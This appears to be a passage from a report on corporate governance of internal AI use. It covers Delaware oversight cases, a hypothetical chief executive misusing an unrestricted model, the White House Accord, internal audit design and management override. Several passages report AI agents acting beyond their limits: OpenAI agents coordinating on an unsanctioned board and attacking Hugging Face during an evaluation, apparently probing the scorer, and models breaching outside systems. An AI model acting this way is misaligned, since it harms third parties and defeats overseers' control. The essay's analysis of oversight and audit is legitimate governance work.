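A listeria outbreak in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people and led to a ruling much less favourable to directors. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived a suit that a lower court had dismissed, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell's directors had no committee on food safety and no regular time for discussing it. Managers reported to them on operations but decided whether those reports covered food safety, according to an account of the ruling on JD Supra, a legal commentary site. The court said that the duty to oversee "would be a chimera" if such an arrangement were enough for an "essential and mission critical" matter. Food safety was critical because Blue Bell made little besides ice cream and could not stay in business if its product was unsafe to eat.

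In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing, where two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. She found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure. Before the first crash, in October 2018, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way of hearing about it. Afterwards, the directors treated the crash as a publicity problem rather than a warning about the aircraft, and the second crash came in March 2019. Boeing's insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

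Internal AI use closely resembles the Blue Bell case in one respect. If the chief executive decides whether the board hears about employees' use of the strongest models, the board depends on the same sort of discretion as Blue Bell's board did, and the chief executive may be the one misusing a model.

### The duty of officers, including the chief executive

For years the oversight cases concerned directors, but in January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers owe the duty too, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers* recounts that the defendant was David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources. King & Spalding's *Delaware Chancery Court Holds Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* notes that the chief executive and the chief compliance officer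 will probably have company-wide duties, while other officers answer mostly for their own areas.

In the hypothetical test case, the chief executive would have a duty to watch for his own misuse, but the duty is more useful when applied to his head of security. Laster reasoned that officers with oversight duties report to the board, so a head of security who reported an alert about the chief executive only to him would be at some risk of breaching the duty. The administrator who arranged the access would probably be too junior to count as an officer.

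This duty is hard to enforce. On 1 March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings they received. In the same ruling, he said that directors must monitor all "central compliance risks", not just mission-critical ones (Goodwin, 2023). He also dismissed the claims against Fairhurst, because an impartial board could decide whether to sue its officer. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) points out that this left the weight of the January opinion in doubt.

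The McDonald's board dismissed the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in 2019 over a relationship with an employee. According to the company's 2020 suit against him, investigators searched his phone and found no sign of other relationships because he had deleted the relevant emails. Copies remained on the company's server, where nobody looked until an employee's tip in July 2020. The company later recovered pay and shares worth more than $105 million. Keeping a copy outside the executive's control helped, but only once somebody had a reason to look at it.

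### SolarWinds and harm without a broken law

In 2020 Russian hackers planted malicious code in software from SolarWinds, which passed it on to thousands of customers. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity, and Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). Reynolds (2022) observes that he did so even though cybersecurity was mission critical for a company that sold online software.

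SolarWinds had assigned cybersecurity to board committees. One committee was briefed on it in 2019 but did not report to the full board on the subject before the attack. Glasscock thought this a poor arrangement but would not infer bad faith from it. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues (2022) analyse the ruling for boards in *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk*. It also mattered that no law had been broken. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* explains that the oversight claims that survived dismissal had generally involved violations of "positive law", meaning binding statutes and regulations as opposed to good practice. SC Media (2023) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in May 2023 for the reasons Glasscock had given.

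Delaware judges had drawn a similar line after the financial crisis. In a 2009 case, Citigroup shareholders claimed that the bank's directors had not monitored its exposure to bad mortgages. The claim failed. The lawyer Cydney Posner contrasts it with a typical Caremark claim because it concerned business risk, not misconduct or lawbreaking. Companies take business risks to make money, and judges do not want to punish directors when those risks turn out badly.

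### A board that never asks about internal use

If the directors of the company in the test case had never asked for a report on how staff use its models, and shareholders sued them once the chief executive's campaign against the regulators became public, the shareholders would have a respectable argument. Models are the company's only important product, as ice cream was Blue Bell's. The directors would know that staff constantly use versions more dangerous than those the public gets. They could hardly claim that insider misuse was unimaginable if the company's own safety plans named insiders as a threat, as Anthropic's have. A chief executive who illegally pressures officials to help his company also looks more like the employees in *Caremark* than like the Russian hackers, outsiders who harmed SolarWinds.

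The directors would reply that they had a reporting system. Almost any large AI company has a security team and a committee that hears about safety, and the directors in *Stone* escaped liability even though the bank's system had plainly failed. They could add that the chief executive had hidden his conduct from them, which Allen expected to happen sometimes under any system. The shareholders would still have to show that the directors knew they were neglecting a duty, and no court has yet said that directors must ask about internal model use.

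The outcome would depend largely on how broadly the judge defined the risk. Delaware judges have asked whether directors oversaw "food safety" or "airplane safety", not whether they asked about each way food or aircraft can become dangerous. A committee that discusses tests of new public models might be enough if the risk is "model safety", but if the risk is misuse by people with access to unrestricted models, the committee's minutes might not mention it. The broader definition is closer to past practice and favours the directors.

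It also matters whether insider misuse is a legal risk or a business risk, and the answer depends on what the insider does.

| Misuse | Kind of risk | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive threatens or bribes officials to help the company | Legal, since someone acting for the company breaks the law | *Caremark* |
| An engineer steals model weights and sells them | Mainly business, since the company is the victim of a crime | SolarWinds |
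| Staff use an unrestricted model against company policy but within the law | Business | Citigroup |
| Managers ignore controls on internal use that a statute makes binding | Legal | *Marchand* |

The new state AI laws move some cases into the bottom row. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. If a company promises in its plan to control staff access, failing to do so can break the law as well as company policy. A JD Supra commentary on the SolarWinds ruling recommends that directors of companies subject to cybersecurity rules work to ensure their companies comply, and the same advice applies to AI rules. But a law about catastrophes may not cover a plan to pressure a few officials, and it does not by itself require the board to read the chief executive's prompts.

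Internal use seems mission critical, because an insider who abused the models that write a developer's code and help test its safety could damage the product, its security and the company's standing with governments. Laster's phrase "central compliance risks" makes the mission-critical label less decisive where a law applies.

A suit claiming only that directors failed to ask about internal use would probably fail today if the company had a working safety committee. It would be much stronger if the board had no way to learn about internal use, and stronger still if directors had received one credible warning about the chief executive and not followed up. Directors can reduce their legal exposure with fairly little effort by asking for a regular report and discussing it, even if the report does not cover the chief executive's own use of the models.

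### Public benefit corporations and the people who can sue them

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Members of the public harmed by a dangerous model are among the people affected. But the statute gives them no right to sue, and under it directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

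Only shareholders who together hold at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. At a private company worth $500 billion, 2 percent would be worth $10 billion. The statute also protects directors who make an informed, disinterested balancing decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. That protection applies to decisions, so it does little for directors who never considered the question. An ordinary oversight claim does not rest on the balancing duty, so it should not require a 2 percent holding.

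Others may have more power over directors than minority shareholders do. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the company's directors through a special class of shares, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating company. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it accepted conditions from Delaware's attorney general, including that its directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. Directors would still have to find out what is in the log, but these arrangements weaken the excuse that investigating the chief executive would hurt the share price.

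### Who can inspect the company's books

Shareholders can demand to inspect a company's books and records before they sue if they have a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing, which requires much less than proof. The *Marchand* and Boeing plaintiffs used this right to obtain board minutes that never mentioned food safety or aircraft safety, which allowed them to argue that the directors had never discussed the subject. Simpson Thacher expected the McDonald's rulings to produce more of these demands than lawsuits.

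In March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. The amended statute lists what a shareholder can normally inspect, mainly the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to the board in connection with its actions, recent financial statements, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The list does not include emails or computer logs. If a company has kept no minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get anything more, a shareholder has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential to the purpose of the inspection.

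Under the amendments, shareholders would therefore normally be unable to obtain a usage record unless a manager had given it to the board. In the test case, a shareholder might discover from the minutes that directors never discussed internal use, which would help with a claim that they had no reporting system. The minutes would not reveal the six weeks of sessions.

A sitting director has much wider access. Delaware judges have long treated a director's right to company information as nearly unlimited when the request relates to the director's job, and a director can go to court if management refuses. So any director in the test case could have asked for the log, including the entries under the chief executive's name. But the director would have to know the log existed and suspect it was worth reading, and would probably have to request it from managers who report to the chief executive.

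### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had trouble getting information from their chief executive even though they had the power to dismiss him. They removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, announcing that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with them. A non-profit then controlled OpenAI, and its directors answered to no shareholders, so they had more legal freedom to act than most boards.

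Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Sam Altman, explained her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Much of the directors' evidence came from other executives. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, and that most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

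The dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and the company brought Altman back under a mostly new board. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, and its lawyers held dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also criticised the board for acting without warning, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

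Toner's account and the review differ on how much safety had to do with the dismissal, and the public cannot settle the question from a summary. Both are consistent with the directors having relied on the chief executive and on colleagues willing to contradict him. The directors gathered evidence secretly, in a hurry and mostly from people who worked for him. The dispute was about candour, not anyone's use of a model, but a board that suspected its chief executive of misusing one would face the same difficulty. It would be better placed if it already received reports on internal use from someone the chief executive could not dismiss. Standing committees can help, and the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes one at board level.

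WilmerHale's review also came after the crisis, and the directors who commissioned it had taken office when Altman returned. An outside law firm can read records that a board lacks the time and expertise to examine, but the board chooses the firm, sets its questions and decides how much to publish.

### Money after the harm

Derivative suits are even slower. Boeing's shareholders won the right to proceed in September 2021, nearly three years after the first crash. The $237.5 million settlement went to the company, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

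Shareholders of Facebook, now Meta, came closer to a judgment. They sued in 2018 after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users without their consent. They claimed that Mark Zuckerberg and other directors had knowingly let the company violate a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, which imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook in 2019. They had a much stronger basis for their claim than the SolarWinds shareholders did, because Facebook was already under a binding order. They also obtained internal documents through a books-and-records case in 2019, before the legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records.

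The shareholders wanted about $8 billion. The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had testified. They did not disclose the terms at the time. According to court papers filed that November, the payment to Meta was $190 million, a little over 2 percent of what the shareholders had sought. Because the parties settled, no judge ruled on what Zuckerberg and the directors had known.

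The prospect of such a suit is some deterrent to a chief executive tempted to misuse a model, though insurers and the company often pay most of the cost of oversight claims. The suit also depends on the company having suffered a loss. In the test case, six weeks of planning would have cost the company nothing, so even a shareholder who learned of them would have had no damages to claim until the officials came under pressure and somebody found out why.

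## The White House Accord: internal audit, outside evaluators and a board committee

Lawsuits against directors come after the harm, so they do little to get usage records read while the misuse is still going on. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six technology companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to set up checks that might get them read in time. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that tests the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that hears from all of them. "Super intelligence" is the term President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence".

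*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The Accord is a voluntary one-page agreement, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, compared it to a constitution.

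### What the companies promised

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes all four commitments. None of them mentions usage records, so the last column of the table shows what each could involve if a company chose to apply it to those records.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Possible work on usage records |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Logging sessions and raising alerts |
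| Internal team | To make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that someone fixes any problems | Testing whether the log is complete and who can edit it |
| External auditor or evaluator | To assess independently whether the same controls work | Repeating those tests without relying on management's word |
| Independent board committee | To oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that someone fixes any problems | Asking about any account, including the chief executive's |

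A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its alignment is how far it pursues the goals its developers intended. The companies did not agree on how to measure either. Kumari points out that the Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed instead to meet regularly and write standards themselves.

### Whether misuse by staff counts

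The commitments cover what models do but barely cover the people using them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes an opening sentence on the need for controls to ensure that a company's technology "behaves as intended". In the hypothetical test case, a model that the company trained not to refuse is behaving as intended when the chief executive asks for a plan to pressure officials and it writes one.

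The companies' promise to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" has a similar weakness, because the signatories did not specify whose intentions count. If an executive told an agent to break into a regulator's email, that executive would have intended the access. Most readers would take the phrase to mean the company's intentions, and few companies have a policy that allows such break-ins. But in a dispute about what the company had authorised, the chief executive's word would be important evidence.

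It is also unclear whether "deployment" includes internal use. Researchers who write about internal deployment would say it does, in which case the company's promise to monitor would cover the six weeks in the test case. In the industry, though, the word often means release to customers. A model that only staff can use would then fall between training and deployment, the gap that Kwon and Casper found in earlier rules.

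The Accord would probably still cover some misuse by staff. Its controls are to cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". Monitoring software for dangerous biology should react to a request for a pathogen no matter who typed it, and an engineer who used a model to attack a hospital's network might trigger the same controls as a model that did so unprompted. A chief executive who used a model to study officials' debts and family troubles in order to pressure them would not trigger the controls, because political pressure is not on the list. The word "like" would let a company add political pressure, or insider misuse in general, but no company has promised to do so.

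The accord probably emphasises models because its signatories were responding to recent incidents in which the models themselves were the problem. Infosecurity Magazine connects the wording on hacking to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during evaluations, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

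### The dates agreed in December

The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set some deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" for its board committee to have met to review compliance.

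These dates apply mostly to preparations. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, that there is no deadline for finishing an audit, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are meant to monitor. According to the same article, the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which is convenient but gives the industry some say over what the government hears.

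The White House's description of the auditor's job also changed between September and December. In the Accord, the outsider assesses whether the company's controls work. In the December statement, the company hires an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor monitoring safety might run tests on a new model every few months and never look at the controls on staff access, while assessing those controls would require finding out who can open a helpful-only model and whether that access is logged. Either description allows the auditor to do both jobs, but a company that wanted a narrow engagement could cite the December wording to justify it.

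The companies lack a shared standard, and agreeing on one will be hard because competitors who meet to set common rules risk breaking antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The government could remove much of this risk by writing the standard itself, but it has left the work to the companies.

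The companies also claimed that the four layers would give the public confidence that the technology works as intended. But the reports go to the board committee, and no company has to publish its auditor's findings, the auditor's name or the scope of the work. According to Crowell & Moring, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Investor Advisory Committee recommended in 2025 that listed companies disclose how their boards oversee AI. Under such a rule, outsiders would at least know whether the directors had discussed the subject.

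### Who would enforce the promises

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the commitments. A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and may lose favour with an administration that regulates it and buys its products.

Trump said at the signing that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". He has since given the subject to the task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that should end in mid-February 2027. The task force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to report on AI risk in three areas, one of which is "model control and accountability".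 Internal use would fit naturally there, but the Accord does not give the task force a right to read a company's records.

A company that broke its commitments might still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). If a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC would have a much weaker case if the company had only said that it aimed to hire an auditor.

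The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start", and Amodei said that the companies were still discussing how to address the risks. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, includes many of the same ideas, according to Crowell & Moring. Until such a law passes, the companies can revise their commitments at will.

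### The case for internal audit

Companies in finance and other regulated industries have long had internal audit teams, which test management's controls. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should have them too. He defines such a team as independent of senior management. It is usually the last of three lines of defence: the staff who build and run a product deal with its risks day to day, specialists in risk and security advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both groups.

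Schuett expected internal audit to improve risk management, give directors a more accurate view of the dangers and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. He conceded that there was little empirical evidence for these benefits. Auditors cost money and slow other people's work, and they help only if they are able and willing to find faults. He recommended an internal audit team as an additional layer of defence that companies could copy from established practice.

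The Accord's internal team resembles internal audit, but the signatories did not promise that it would be independent of management. The board committee is to receive reports from "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the signatories had something like internal audit in mind. But a company could appoint a team inside its security department, pay it from that department's budget and still keep its promise.

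The team is also supposed to ensure that problems get fixed. Professional internal auditors try to leave fixes to management, because anyone who designs a fix will find it awkward to report later that it failed. Their standards treat auditors' objectivity as impaired when they review work they were responsible for in the previous year. A company can avoid this problem by having its team track fixes without carrying them out.

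An internal auditor's direct line to the board is most clearly useful when executives have heard a warning and done little about it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and that the company ignored them. An internal auditor who learned of such concerns could take them to the directors without first persuading the executives.

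### Setting up the team

A December 2025 paper on implementing internal audit at frontier developers covers the audit's scope and cost, where the auditors come from, whom they report to and what they can access. Each of these choices affects whether auditors would find the six weeks in the test case.

If the scope is limited to tests of models, they would not. Auditors would have to examine staff access as well, and even then they could easily look in the wrong place. Suppose they draw log entries at random and read them. If *p* is the share of entries that belong to the chief executive and *n* is the number of entries they draw, then

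chance of drawing at least one of his entries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The company's 5,000 staff, sending 50 requests each per working day, produce 7.5 million entries in six weeks. If the chief executive also sends 50 a day, he accounts for 1,500 of them, or 0.02 percent. A sample of 1,000 entries would have an 18 percent chance of including any of his. For a 95 percent chance, the auditors would need about 15,000 entries, which would take 250 hours to read at a minute each.

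Auditors do much better if they begin with permissions. A company might let 40 people use a model that does not refuse requests. An auditor could check the reason for each grant within a few days, and a grant to the chief executive would stand out as worth a closer look, because he has no research that requires such a model. The auditor should also compare the list of grants with the records of the servers that run the model, in case the administrator never wrote one down. Neither check involves reading anyone's prompts, so an executive would find it harder to object on privacy grounds.

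The company can employ the auditors itself, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees get to know the systems and can inspect without notice, but their careers depend on the company. An outside firm has other clients, so it can be blunter, though it needs time to understand how researchers use the models and might lose the contract if its findings were unwelcome. A mixed team seems best for auditing internal use, because an auditor needs both technical knowledge of the log and some protection from the people whose activity it records.

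Who the auditors report to matters more than where they come from. If the chief executive can dismiss the head of internal audit, cut the budget or remove a subject from the annual audit plan, the auditors will probably not examine the chief executive's own account. Companies with established audit teams usually give these decisions to a board committee and let the head of audit meet the directors without managers present. The chief executive often still handles routine matters such as expenses.

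Auditors with access to every prompt would need checking too, as the government's analysts do. Prompts at an AI company can contain research secrets, personal messages and dangerous information about weapons. Companies can reduce the risk by routinely showing auditors only access lists and metadata, letting them open the full text only when they record a reason, and logging the auditors' own searches. The person under review must not be the one who approves access to the full text. An audit charter that requires the chief executive's consent for sensitive records would let the chief executive keep auditors from reading the sessions that most need review.

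An internal audit team would probably burden a company more by taking up researchers' time than by adding to its budget. If ten auditors cost $500,000 each per year, including their tools, the team costs $5 million, which is little for a company spending billions on computing power. But researchers would have to spend time answering questions and justifying their permissions. Companies racing to release models have reason to resent this, and managers will be tempted to meet the Accord's requirement with a small team that causes little trouble.

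### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can visit a company for a single review or stay there. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its competitors. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. The Accord, signed 17 days later, does not require companies to embed evaluators, and an annual visit could satisfy it.

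An evaluator who works at a company for a year is better placed to examine internal use than one who visits for a fortnight and sees what the company has prepared. The long-term evaluator learns which projects never appear in the official reports and can ask why a manager has an unusual permission. The nuclear regulator's resident inspectors work in a similar way, but they have legal powers and the government pays them. An embedded evaluator works under an agreement with the company, and the company can limit what the evaluator sees, insist on confidentiality or decline to renew the agreement. Evaluators who work alongside a team for months may also come to share its view of which risks are acceptable.

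Trump seemed doubtful about using outside evaluators at all. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters at the signing, because the models are so complex. That complexity does make it hard to predict what a model will do, but it matters little when checking who used one, which requires an access list and a log.

### What METR and Redwood did

In the summer of 2026, two outside organisations examined OpenAI's records after its agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. They were METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Both published findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

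METR called its work a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Reaching that conclusion required the full text of what the agents had written.

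METR and Redwood are private organisations that cannot compel disclosure, so they needed OpenAI's consent to see its internal records. OpenAI had a strong incentive to agree, because the attack was already public and outside confirmation would make its account more credible. A company whose chief executive had secretly misused a model would have a strong incentive to refuse.

METR's investigation also covered only agents in one incident, over a period that the reviewers knew in advance. The reviewers did not set out to check how OpenAI's employees use its models. METR used the word "seemed" when describing the agents' motives, which leaves room for other explanations. Still, the work shows that outsiders can make sense of a very large record quickly, since the findings came out little more than five weeks after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July.

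Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. In the test case, the officials would not complain during the six weeks because they would not yet know that anyone was making plans about them. A review that starts only after an incident would therefore start too late.

### Who audits the auditors

Desai (2026), who works in the auditing business, criticises the Accord's third layer in *Schellman CEO*. She argues that the companies agreed to independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In her example, a firm helps design a company's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on those controls. Customers might read the report as a verdict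 on the whole system.

Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems, as the article discloses. Her suggested remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules would bring business to firms that are already accredited and make it harder for newcomers to compete. But anyone can check her main claim against the Accord's text, which does not address these points. She also concedes that assurance firms like hers are not automatically qualified to judge every aspect of an AI system, and warns that expensive assessments could shut out smaller developers.

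The history of financial auditing supports her concern. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. No federal body does the same for AI auditors, though Crowell & Moring note that California enacted a process for validating them in October 2026.

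Accreditation could do harm if it came too early. METR and Redwood are research organisations, and a rule that admitted only established assurance firms might have excluded the people best able to interpret the agents' messages. Checks on staff access need less specialised knowledge of AI, and assurance firms have tested access controls in other industries for decades. It would make sense for technical evaluators to study the models and assurance firms to examine permissions and logs, under the same conflict-of-interest rules. The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows a company to hire just one of the two, and most will probably choose model testers.

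Desai gives the example of an evaluator under pressure to soften a finding, a problem that is more serious when the finding concerns an executive. If the chief executive's staff choose the evaluator, negotiate the scope and approve the invoice, the evaluator has commercial reasons not to ask about the chief executive's account. The board committee should make those decisions instead, and the contract should let the evaluator speak to the directors privately. The signatories promised that the committee would receive the auditors' reports, but not that it would hire the auditors.

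### The committee that receives the reports

OpenAI already had a safety committee with more separation from management than the Accord requires. When it restructured in October 2025, it made commitments about the committee to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had the power to challenge the restructuring. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not the operating company's. It can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair cannot sit on the operating company's board but can attend that board's meetings as an observer and receive the safety and security information its directors receive.

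These undertakings are firmer than the Accord because OpenAI gave them to officials who can go to court. But the committee's best-known power is over releases, and a model that only staff use has not been released. The chair's right to information also depends on what the company's directors get, so if managers don't tell them about internal use, the chair won't hear about it in their meetings and will have to ask.

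At other companies, the committee could be less independent than the word suggests. The signatories did not define "independent", which under stock-exchange rules generally refers to directors who are not employees and have no relationship with the company that would compromise their judgment. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace any director who investigates him, so even directors who meet the formal test may hesitate to do so.

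If the company in the test case had carried out the Accord with a team and an outside evaluator who looked only at models, the committee would have received accurate reports about cybersecurity and biosecurity, none of which mentioned the chief executive. If its auditors had also reviewed permissions every month, they would probably have found his access to the unrestricted model within the six weeks. The committee could then have asked for the session text while it still existed, if the auditors had gone to the directors first and the administrator had not already deleted the entries.

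## Executives who bypass the record: management override and the Wall Street messaging fines

The chief executive in the hypothetical test case got access by asking an administrator for it. Financial auditors call this management override, when executives use their authority to bypass controls that bind everyone else. Auditing standards assume that it could happen at any company. The Wall Street messaging fines are evidence of how senior people in finance behave when the law requires their firms to keep their messages.

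### Why auditors presume that override is possible

Most controls over a company's accounts depend on one person checking another. A clerk cannot pay an invoice until a manager approves it, and the finance chief can question the manager. But few employees can safely refuse an order from the finance chief.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after Enron's collapse. Its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, warns that managers can alter accounting records themselves, order employees to do it or ask for their help, while the controls appear to be working. Auditors in many other countries follow standards set by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) states that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by other employees.

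Both boards therefore require tests for override in every audit, even when the auditor has known the finance chief for ten years and trusts her. The requirement also makes the tests easier to carry out, because auditors can begin them without accusing a paying client of anything.

The revised international standard applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so the first audits of calendar-year companies under it will cover 2027. *ISA (UK) 240*, issued by the British regulator, the FRC, has the same start date. The presumption about override predates the revision, which mainly strengthens what auditors must do when they suspect fraud and what they must tell the public about it.

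### What auditors have to test

A journal entry records a transaction or adjustment in the company's ledger. Auditors must ask accounting staff about odd entries, select some entries to examine and look for evidence that supports them. The PCAOB lists features that often mark a false entry, including a seldom-used account, an author who does not normally make entries, a date after the books should have closed and a suspiciously round number. Auditors cannot select an entry that is missing from the list of entries, so the IAASB also requires evidence that the list is complete. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025) reports that auditors commonly skip this check.

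Companies also have to estimate many figures, such as how many customers will fail to pay. An executive who wants higher profits can choose an optimistic estimate without forging anything, so auditors compare earlier estimates with what happened. A company that expected 2 percent of its customers not to pay, when 5 percent didn't, may have been unlucky. But if its estimates are too optimistic four years in a row, each time by just enough to meet its profit target, its managers are probably biased.

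Auditors have to find out the purpose of any large transaction outside the normal course of business. They read the contract and, under the PCAOB's rules, check whether somebody approved the transaction in line with company policy. Warning signs include a needlessly complicated chain of companies, a hidden connection between the other party and the managers, and a deal signed just before year-end and undone just after it.

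The IAASB also requires auditors to vary their tests unpredictably, since a manager who knows what auditors will examine can prepare for it. Even a careful audit can fail. The PCAOB concedes that auditors rarely authenticate documents and that several people telling the same false story can deceive them.

### WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telephone company, paid other carriers to use their networks. These payments, known as line costs, were its largest expense. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief, had his staff record billions of dollars of them as investments, which spread the cost over many years and raised current profits. In June 2002 the company announced that it had misrecorded about $3.8 billion. Investigators later found more, and according to BTW Media, the company acknowledged overstating its income by about $9 billion between 1999 and early 2002. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford,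 Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), prepared for WorldCom's board, covered exaggerated revenues as well as the line costs.

WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also audited Enron. According to a University of New Mexico case study, Andersen met the board's audit committee in February 2002 and signed off on WorldCom's processes for recording line costs. Neither Andersen nor the committee discovered the fraud. eWeek reported that the bankruptcy examiner concluded the committee's members had "barely scratched beneath the surface" of the accounting questions they reviewed.

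Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's head of internal audit, uncovered it. Her department normally examined operations and left the accounts to Andersen. In the spring of 2002 she and a few colleagues began looking into the company's investment spending, often working at night, and found large entries with no supporting documents. Sullivan, to whom she reported day to day, asked her to postpone the audit. She went instead to Max Bobbitt, the audit committee chair, and continued. The accountants who had made the entries could not justify them to her team. The company dismissed Sullivan within weeks.

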